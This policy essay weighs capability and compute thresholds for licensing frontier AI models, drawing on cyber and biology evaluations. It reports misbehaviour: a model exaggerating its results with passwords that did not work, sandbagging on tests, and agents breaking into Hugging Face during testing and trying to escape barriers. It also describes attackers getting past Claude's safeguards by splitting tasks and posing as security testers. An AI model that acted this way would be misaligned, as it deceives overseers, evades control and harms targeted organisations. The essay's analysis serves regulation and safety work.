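### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers used its model Claude to do most of the work. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

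The attackers used Claude Code, a version of the model that can write and run programs. They got around its safeguards by splitting the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own and by telling Claude it was working for a security company on a legitimate test. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, while people chose the targets and approved the most important decisions.

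If this account is accurate, it partly answers the objection about undefended networks, since at least some of the victims were large organisations that presumably had security staff. But it does not show a model defeating those defences alone, because skilled people built the system that directed Claude and stepped in at the most important points.

Security researchers outside Anthropic had doubts about the account. They complained mainly that the company had not published the technical details that usually accompany such reports, including the internet addresses and files the attackers used. Other organisations need these to check the claim and find out whether the same group has attacked them. Some researchers also doubted that the model had acted as independently as Anthropic said.

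The figure of 80% to 90% is hard to interpret. A model that scans thousands of machines performs most of the actions in an attack, but choosing the target and deciding which stolen information is valuable may require more skill. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved.

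The campaign is therefore good evidence that capable attackers found a frontier model useful in 2025, since they relied on it heavily. It is weak evidence for Bengio's concern about unskilled attackers, because a state-sponsored group already has the expertise he feared a model would replace. The model probably let the same people work faster and attack more organisations at once.

### OpenAI's two classifications

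In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework for the first time. It described the classification of the model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which specialises in programming, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach "Critical", the level above High, and in September it announced that Astra had reached that level.

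OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in seven months. A legislature might take longer than that to pass an amendment, so a licensing law that listed particular cyber skills could be out of date before it took effect.

The September classification also went further than the precautionary decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI made on biology in 2025. Within a month, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out that Astra had a dangerous cyber capability to saying that it did. A law requiring proof of a dangerous capability would probably have covered Astra, although OpenAI itself would have supplied the proof.

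### How cyber compares with biology

Cyber capabilities are easier to measure than biological ones, partly because feedback is quick. A program written to break into a computer usually works or fails within seconds, and a model can read the error message, change the program and try again. Beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial might wait days to learn whether their cells had grown. A model can also complete the whole cyber task without a person doing any physical work, so tacit knowledge, which complicates forecasts about biological weapons, is a smaller obstacle.

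Cyber tests are also much cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Ten attempts would cost about $850, not counting the cost of the experts who built the range. The biology trial offered its participants nearly 24,000 hours of laboratory time in total. A regulator could afford to repeat a cyber test, but not a laboratory trial, for every new version of a model.

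Low costs also help attackers. If a full attempt costs $85, a criminal can afford to fail many times, at least against organisations that do not notice the failed attempts.

Real misuse is also easier to observe in cyberattacks, because criminals attack computer networks every day, while biological attacks are very rare. Developers can watch for suspicious use of their models, as Anthropic did in 2025, and victims often discover break-ins. A regulator could use such cases to check whether its tests had predicted real harm, and raise or lower the threshold accordingly.

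A victim who finds an intruder's program may not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic could see the espionage campaign only because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have been monitoring them. Marcus's point that tools for measuring cybercrime are missing still applies, because a rise in attacks could have many causes.

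The most important difference for a licensing law is that defenders need the same skill as attackers. Defenders have to find a program's weaknesses before criminals do, so a model that is good at finding them helps both. By May 2026, according to AISI, defenders were reporting significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published advice on using models for this. Biological knowledge also has good uses, such as making vaccines, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software fix.

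This weakens the case for refusing a licence on cyber grounds. If the authority kept a model off the market, attackers with access to a similar one would keep their advantage, while people trying to fix the same software would lose a tool. Refusal makes more sense for biology, where stopping one determined person may matter more than helping many researchers work faster.

The gap between measured ability and feared harm also differs between the two fields. In biology the harm is clear, but nobody has shown that a model would enable a novice to cause it. Models have clearly demonstrated cyber abilities, but taking over 20 machines in an undefended office network is not a catastrophe. In July 2023, Blumenthal imagined a catastrophic attack in which a superhuman AI contaminated Washington's water supply through the public utility system. The Cooling Tower range is closer to that danger than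 The Last Ones is, but it has no active defenders either. A threshold based on completing such a range would identify models useful to attackers but would not show which of them could cause a disaster.

### Access for vetted defenders

An authority could license a model with strong cyber skills for a limited group of users instead of refusing to license it at all. The developer would check who its customers were and give the full model only to those with a good reason to use it, such as security companies, makers of widely used software, and organisations that run power grids or hospitals. Everyone else would get a version that refused dangerous requests, or would have to wait. The scheme would include the identity checks that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023.

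Developers have already restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities without a licensing law. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic gave partners the newer version of Mythos Preview that completed both ranges. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber capabilities.

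Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, builds a model that can find serious weaknesses in the software that hospitals use. Under restricted access, Alder first gives the model to the companies that make the software. They find the weaknesses, write fixes and send them to the hospitals. By the time criminals have a model of similar ability, many of the weaknesses are gone. If Alder had released the model to everyone on the same day, attackers could have started looking for the weaknesses at the same time as defenders.

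The head start may be short. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models from most of 2025, it had found a gap of six to ten months. The open-weight models' safeguards were weak even before anyone removed them. AISI mentioned only occasional refusals, all from DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its testers got past those by asking again a few times.

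In one of these comparisons, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex had four months earlier. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High. The result suggests that an ability that led to restrictions on one model can become available to everyone within months. It does not prove that GLM-5.2 would meet OpenAI's definition of High, because OpenAI uses its own tests.

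The gap was wider for long attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few ranges. It also says that open-weight models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, in which case defenders would have more time than the recent gap implies.

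Price may also erode the advantage. An attempt at the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models. An attacker willing to accept a less capable model can therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

Vetting has problems even while the gap lasts. A large security company will qualify as a defender more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. A vetted organisation can have a dishonest employee, or criminals can steal its password. The developer cannot always tell attack from defence from the request alone, as Anthropic learned when spies told Claude that they were security testers. Checking customers' identity helps more than asking about their purpose, because identity is harder to fake.

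The benefit of a delay also depends on whether defenders use the time to repair software and install the repairs, which takes some organisations months. Those with the fewest security staff are likely to be among the slowest, and their networks most resemble the undefended ones that models can already take over. A licensing rule that delays wide release by half a year would help these organisations only if somebody also paid for the repairs and the staff to install them.

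## Should the trigger be capability or computing power?

Computing power is the better trigger for requiring developers to report on their models and test them, while capability is better for deciding which models to restrict. Officials can apply a compute threshold before training starts, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to a model's skill in biology or hacking. It gets worse every year because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred a capability threshold, but most of the frontier AI rules adopted since then set the threshold as a number of computing operations.

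### How to count training computation

Before training a model, a developer decides how many parameters it will have (N) and how many tokens of data it will learn from (D). The usual approximation for the number of operations is:

$\text{training FLOP} \approx 6 \times N \times D$

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

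If Alder, the hypothetical developer, trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10<sup>25</sup>, which the larger model would exceed and the smaller one would not. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives the threshold in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as 10<sup>26</sup>, which neither model would reach. To reach that threshold with 15.6 trillion tokens, Alder would need a model with slightly more than a trillion parameters.

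*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using computing power as the trigger. Alder knows in advance how much computation it will use, and it can't easily reduce that amount to escape the law, because less computation produces a weaker model if the training methods stay the same. A test score would be easier to manipulate, since Alder might be able to lower it without making the model much less capable.

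Outsiders can also check the figure. An NVIDIA A100 chip running at its full theoretical speed performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a week, so Alder's larger model would occupy 20,000 of these chips for at least ten weeks. A company that rents out chips would notice such a customer and could confirm the total without seeing the model or its data.

A high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $70 million in chip rental and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> would cost about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

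The measure's weakness is that it is only loosely connected to danger. Heim and Koessler themselves call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research has found that models become dangerous at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They say that most supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, saw the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

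### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, combined a capability definition with a compute threshold. The text in the Federal Register (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and usable in many contexts, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order gave three examples of what such a model might do:

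- substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evade human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

This list was closer to a usable capability threshold than anything the witnesses had offered the Senate. The biological example specified a type of user. The cyber example specified a task, which Anderljung and colleagues' version had not done. A model with the underlying ability would meet the definition even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request. But the order did not specify how far the barrier had to fall or what made a cyberattack "powerful", so a developer could not have told from the definition alone whether its model qualified.

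The order used computation to decide who had to report. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and, until then, to apply the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, enough to reach 10<sup>26</sup> in less than 12 days.

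The biological threshold could catch design models far smaller than a chatbot. But at Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations would cost only about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. A threshold low enough to catch specialised models therefore loses one of the main advantages of counting computation, that it leaves small organisations alone.

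Companies above the thresholds had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and who held the model's parameters. They also had to report the results of red teaming, including any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or replicate itself. This was a registration and disclosure requirement rather than licensing, because the government could not refuse permission to train or release a model.

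The Commerce Department surveyed companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September requiring quarterly reports. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It left biological models to a separate survey. On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's order, but the state laws still used the figure of 10<sup>26</sup>.

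### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs C<sub>0</sub> operations now will need this many after *t* years:

$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years. Alder's 70-billion-parameter model uses more than that but is below both the European and American thresholds.

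Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how three rates in that range would change the number of operations needed for a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10<sup>25</sup> is enough |
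|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | About 25 months |
| 10 times | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>23</sup> | 12 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | About 7 months |

The three-year figure in the last row is hard to believe. It would mean that a single A100 chip could do in under three weeks what had recently taken one of the largest training runs in the world. The figure is better read as a sign that such a fast rate could not last than as a forecast. The estimates also cover AI capabilities in general, so skill in virology or hacking might spread to smaller models faster or more slowly.

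Lawmakers could write a statute that lowers the threshold automatically, but the uncertainty makes the schedule hard to set. One based on threefold progress would be far too slow if the true rate were tenfold. *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds will have to fall as efficiency improves, and that controls based on computing power would probably stop working altogether if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

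Other trends are a reason to raise the threshold. Training runs have grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and computation keeps getting cheaper, so more and more ordinary models cross any fixed line. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports figures from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that at least 30 models had passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10<sup>26</sup>. The projections for 2030 are 357 models above 10<sup>25</sup> and 239 above 10<sup>26</sup>.

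The European Union has been arguing about this for more than a year. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The European Commission can change the number without a new act of parliament, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (summarised in LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But it had not committed to an update by April, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

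Changing the computing-power threshold cannot solve both problems. Raising it would miss more of the efficient models that have dangerous abilities, and lowering it would require licenses for hundreds of models that are probably harmless.

### Computation that the thresholds miss

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and programming, and it improved further with more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models in those subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, so SB 1047 would not have covered it.

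Thinking time uses computation when someone runs the model, not when the developer trains it. None of the thresholds in force counts this computation, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). In the paper's hypothetical example, a capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. AISI's cyber tests also suggest that an attacker with a larger budget would get a more dangerous tool from the same model, since Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its token limit.

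This weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that developers can't cut training computation without losing capability. The claim holds while training methods stay the same, as they specified. They also expected any weakening of the link between computation and risk to be gradual, but o1 appeared four months after their paper.

Developers can also build on someone else's work. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to get comparable abilities with much less computation, perhaps staying below the legal threshold. Further training of an existing model takes even less computation. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1% of the original computation, while improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation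 would. A model that used 10<sup>25</sup> operations might then perform like one that used between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

Lawmakers could try to include all this work in the total, but that would complicate the count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because customers may retrain a model many times and measuring each time would be a heavy burden. The AI Act's explanatory text includes later training and the production of artificial training data. The choice mattered less when later training was a tiny share of the total, but Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates of 10% to 20%.

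Suppose Alder uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its main run, and later training makes up 20% of the total, which is then about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Alder's model is above the American threshold only if the law counts the later training as well as the main run.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several harder questions of this kind. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so a law has to specify whether the wasted computation counts toward the threshold. Some future models may keep learning while customers use them, which would blur the difference between training a model and running it. And if a large model produces a more efficient design, a developer could use it to build a powerful successor below the threshold. Lawmakers can answer these questions, but states may answer them differently, and companies will look for the answer that exempts them.

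Toner and Fist expected this and compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A company has little reason to manipulate its figures to avoid a quarterly report, but much more reason to do so to avoid needing a licence that an agency might refuse.

### Computation first, then capability tests

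Heim and Koessler propose using computing power only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The developer may have to take some precautions before testing is complete, such as protecting the parameters against theft, but it could drop them if they prove unnecessary. The principle is that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible requirements. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before it does a full risk assessment.

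Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and passing 10<sup>25</sup> operations only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to Sexton, the American state laws grant no such explicit power. Sexton thinks any legal definition of the frontier should ideally depend on capability.

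A filter works well for harmless models above the threshold, because their developers face only a notification and some tests. But it misses dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. The threshold should therefore be fairly low if crossing it immediately leads only to testing. Testing so many models would be affordable for cyber capabilities. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network cost about $850, so testing all 357 models projected to exceed 10<sup>25</sup> by 2030 would cost around $300,000, not counting staff. Laboratory trials are too expensive to run on every model, so a regulator would need cheap biological tests to choose the few models to put through one.

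Even a low computing threshold misses models that gain their abilities through distillation or long reasoning. The power to designate a model below the threshold helps only if an official notices the model in time, and the developer of an open-weight model may already have published its parameters. Toner and Fist described an alternative in which the law covers a broad group of developers and exempts those who can show that they behave responsibly. This would cover more of the dangerous models, but many small developers would have to prove they deserve an exemption.

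The Trump administration has tried a capability trigger with no compute threshold. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark and use a system's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This avoids the need to count operations, but developers cannot check their own models against a secret test. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be hard to defend in a licensing law, because a company has to be able to find out whether it is about to break the law. The test also leaves out biology, so a model could be excellent at virology and fall outside the definition.

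### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the law regulate developers. The trigger might be a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computation. They expected this to cover five to ten companies in the United States. Governments already regulate banks and insurers as organisations, partly because their products change too quickly for rules about each one. The proposal could work with light or strict duties, so Congress could add a licence requirement. That would be closer to Graham's licence for companies than to Altman's licence for models.

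Regulating companies rather than individual models has clear advantages over a computing threshold. It would have covered o1-mini, however little computation the training took, because OpenAI made it. It would also cover the software a company builds to let its models act on computers. It could require a company to protect its training methods from theft and watch for employees who might sabotage safety systems, which are risks that have little to do with any single model. The duties would apply during training, when dangerous abilities may be emerging but are hardest to measure.

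A spending threshold would also continue to cover the leading companies as efficiency improved, as long as they kept spending heavily. But it would not stop dangerous abilities from reaching organisations that spend much less. A small company that retrains an open-weight model would be exempt, and so would a laboratory that builds a biological design model for $70,000. These are serious gaps in a law about biological weapons, because one careless developer could be enough to enable an attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should replace every other kind of AI regulation, and their proposal does not address specialised systems.

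AI spending can also be hard to measure, because a company could classify some of it as ordinary product development or move it to a partner. But accountants and tax authorities have far more experience with such tricks than anyone has with auditing training runs.

California mixes the two approaches. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and has heavier duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The revenue test protects small businesses, but a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing would also escape the heavier duties. Spending would be a better measure than revenue because it reflects what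 a company can build.

A licensing authority that covers the right companies must still decide which of their models need a license. OpenAI gives only a small group access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, but it also makes far weaker models that anyone can use. A spending threshold would treat all these models alike, so the authority would need capability tests to distinguish them.

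## How could a regulator test whether a model has crossed the line?

A regulator could run cheap automated tests on every frontier model, and slow, expensive trials on the few that do well in them. This would probably catch models far above a capability threshold and clear those far below it. Nearer the threshold, the results will often be unclear, especially in biology, where a trial would need more than 600 people to detect a doubling in beginners' success rate. A licensing law therefore has to specify what happens when testing can't establish whether a model has crossed the line. It also has to define that line more precisely than Sam Altman did when he proposed one to senators.

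### What Altman's threshold leaves open

Altman suggested a biological threshold of "a model that could help create novel biological agents", as quoted by The Washington Times (2023). An official applying those words to a new model from Alder, the hypothetical developer, would first have to decide whom the model must help. Saving an experienced virologist a week of reading and guiding a history student through a procedure are both help, but measuring them takes different experiments. She would also have to decide whether designing an agent on a computer counts, or only making one in a laboratory. And she would need a standard of reliability, because even a model that gives the right advice one time in 20 "could" help.

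The hardest choice is what to compare the model with. Alder's model will look dangerous compared with a library, but harmless compared with an equally capable model from a competitor. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) favours measuring the risk a model adds, but notes that it is still unsettled whether the baseline should include existing AI systems. If companies could also count the systems they expect competitors to release, each could excuse a reckless release by predicting that others would do the same.

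OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, avoids this problem in biology by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. That baseline doesn't rise each time someone releases a better chatbot. However, researchers can only give a comparison group today's internet, which already contains a lot of AI-generated help, so their trials may understate uplift as OpenAI defines it.

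If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other developer.

### How the companies word their thresholds

By mid-2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published policies with capability thresholds. OpenAI's current wording dates from April 2025. The company was rewriting the policy in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the 2025 thresholds were still in use in late October, when Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) described them.

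OpenAI has two capability levels. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of threat. The table compares OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's thresholds for weapons.

| Threshold | Novice or expert | Known or novel | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
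| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Experts, or no human at all | Highly dangerous novel threats; also regulated ones if the model does all the work through connected equipment | Not stated |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automated discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | No human guiding the steps | Previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or new attack strategies | Not stated |
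| Anthropic, weapons, 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not separated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, weapons, 2026 | Not stated | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Not stated |

Altman's phrase is closest to OpenAI's Critical level in biology. At that level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A licensing law that copied the phrase might therefore apply only once a model was so dangerous that its developer should already have stopped work on it.

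OpenAI's biological levels also leave a gap, because they cover helping novices create known threats and helping experts create novel ones. A model that made trained biologists much better at producing a known pathogen would meet neither definition, unless it also helped novices or could carry out the whole process itself.

A test's result could also depend on who counts as a "novice". OpenAI uses the word for someone with a basic relevant technical background, while most participants in the 2025 laboratory trial were undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience. A regulator using OpenAI's threshold might have to recruit more skilled participants than the trial did.

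OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds are hard to test because OpenAI doesn't define "reasonably hardened" targets or say how many systems count as "many". Success on an undefended cyber range, such as AISI's, also can't show that a model meets the part of the High threshold about hardened targets.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, words its capability thresholds almost the same way as the company's *Preparedness Framework* but sets a much lower level of harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI had worked backwards from the harm it was willing to risk, the two documents would probably have different capability thresholds.

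Whether a model has crossed the line also depends on tests that the Preparedness Framework does not specify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. OpenAI sets scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, but then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Although that flexibility is sensible inside a company, under a licensing law Alder would need to know which tests the authority will use and what result counts against it.

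### Setting a limit on risk

Koessler and colleagues describe a more direct approach, a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

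A simple calculation of biological risk multiplies three numbers:

$\text{expected deaths a year} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{deaths per success}$

Suppose 10 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack, each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. These numbers are invented. Expected deaths are $10 \times 0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ a year. If Alder's model doubles the chance of success, it adds 100 expected deaths a year. If it also encourages five more groups to try, it adds 200 in total.

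Nobody knows any of these inputs well. The next table assumes the same number of attempts with and without the model, and shows the results when each input can vary over a wide plausible range.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Increase in each attempt's chance of success | 0.02 percentage points | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
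| Deaths the model adds each year | 0.4 | 100 | 25,000 |

The highest estimate is 62,500 times the lowest. If the legal limit were 10 extra expected deaths a year, the model would be at one twenty-fifth of the limit on the lowest estimate and 2,500 times the limit on the highest.

Better tests of the model would improve only the second input. Even if a perfect trial put the increase at exactly 0.1 points, the estimate could still be anywhere from 2 to 5,000 deaths a year. The other two inputs depend on how many people want to carry out an attack and how well society would respond. Neither companies nor governments could make a good estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know more about what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

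Whether a model passes also depends on how the limit is defined. Many regulators set separate limits for disasters that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In the invented example, even the low estimate gives an extra one-in-2,500 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000. The model would pass a limit of 10 expected deaths, but its added risk would be 400 times the most lenient of these disaster limits.

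A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose low inputs for the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the total. They see advantages in risk thresholds, such as making cyber and biological dangers comparable, but think the estimates are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

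That is the right order for a licensing law. Officials could use the rough calculation to decide how much uplift the country should tolerate, then test models against that limit. They would have to defend their assumptions in public only once, when they wrote the rule, rather than argue about the number of terrorists each time Alder applied for a licence.

### How a test can give the wrong answer

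Testers most often underestimate a model by using it badly, such as by asking poor questions, giving it too little time, or leaving out software that a determined attacker would connect to it. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing each model at its strongest settings with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more from a model after release. Its policy therefore provides for new tests when a major change makes the old results out of date, such as letting customers train the model further or publishing its parameters. A licence based on a single test would need a similar rule.

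A model that refuses dangerous questions can look as if it doesn't know the answers. OpenAI tests capability with a version that almost never refuses, and assesses safeguards separately. A regulator needs both results, because the capability test measures what someone could do with stolen or published parameters, and the safeguards test measures what a hostile customer could do with the product. If the model is open-weight, testers should also try training it further, because anyone who downloads it can do the same.

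OpenAI classed GPT-6.1 Terra as Critical in cybersecurity, yet in October 2026 it released the model to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users, with the protections it had built for GPT-6 Astra. The capability test did not keep the model off the market, so the public's safety depends largely on whether those protections work.

A model might work out that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability. The Frontier Governance Framework lists the ability to "subtly underperform when instructed" in its lowest tier for loss of control, and the ability to evade detection reliably across many kinds of test in its middle tier. A model in the middle tier could make its own biology results worthless, so a regulator should check for sandbagging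 before it trusts a low score in biology or hacking.

**Leaked questions.** If a test's questions and answers are in the training data, a model may have memorised the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, or 52%, and seem more dangerous than it is. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but makes it harder for Alder to check its model before applying for a licence.

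A test can become too easy to measure the most capable models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that another OpenAI model scored 76% in November. Another gain of that size would exceed the maximum score. Once models reach that maximum, the test, like AISI's cyber tasks, would no longer show how far a model is above the threshold, so a regulator would have to keep building harder tests.

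Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed a measure that does not run out of questions. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, they want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed capability limits. Those limits would be based on *perplexity*, along with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way to express the loss, L, the measure of a model's errors in predicting text:

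$\text{perplexity} = \exp(L)$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely next pieces of text. Developers can forecast perplexity well, but it has much the same weakness as a compute threshold because it measures general ability rather than skill in virology or hacking. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

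Testing can be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then cut its research systems off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models now test the barriers by trying to break out. A public agency that tested models' hacking skills would need barriers at least as good.

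### How large a biology trial would have to be

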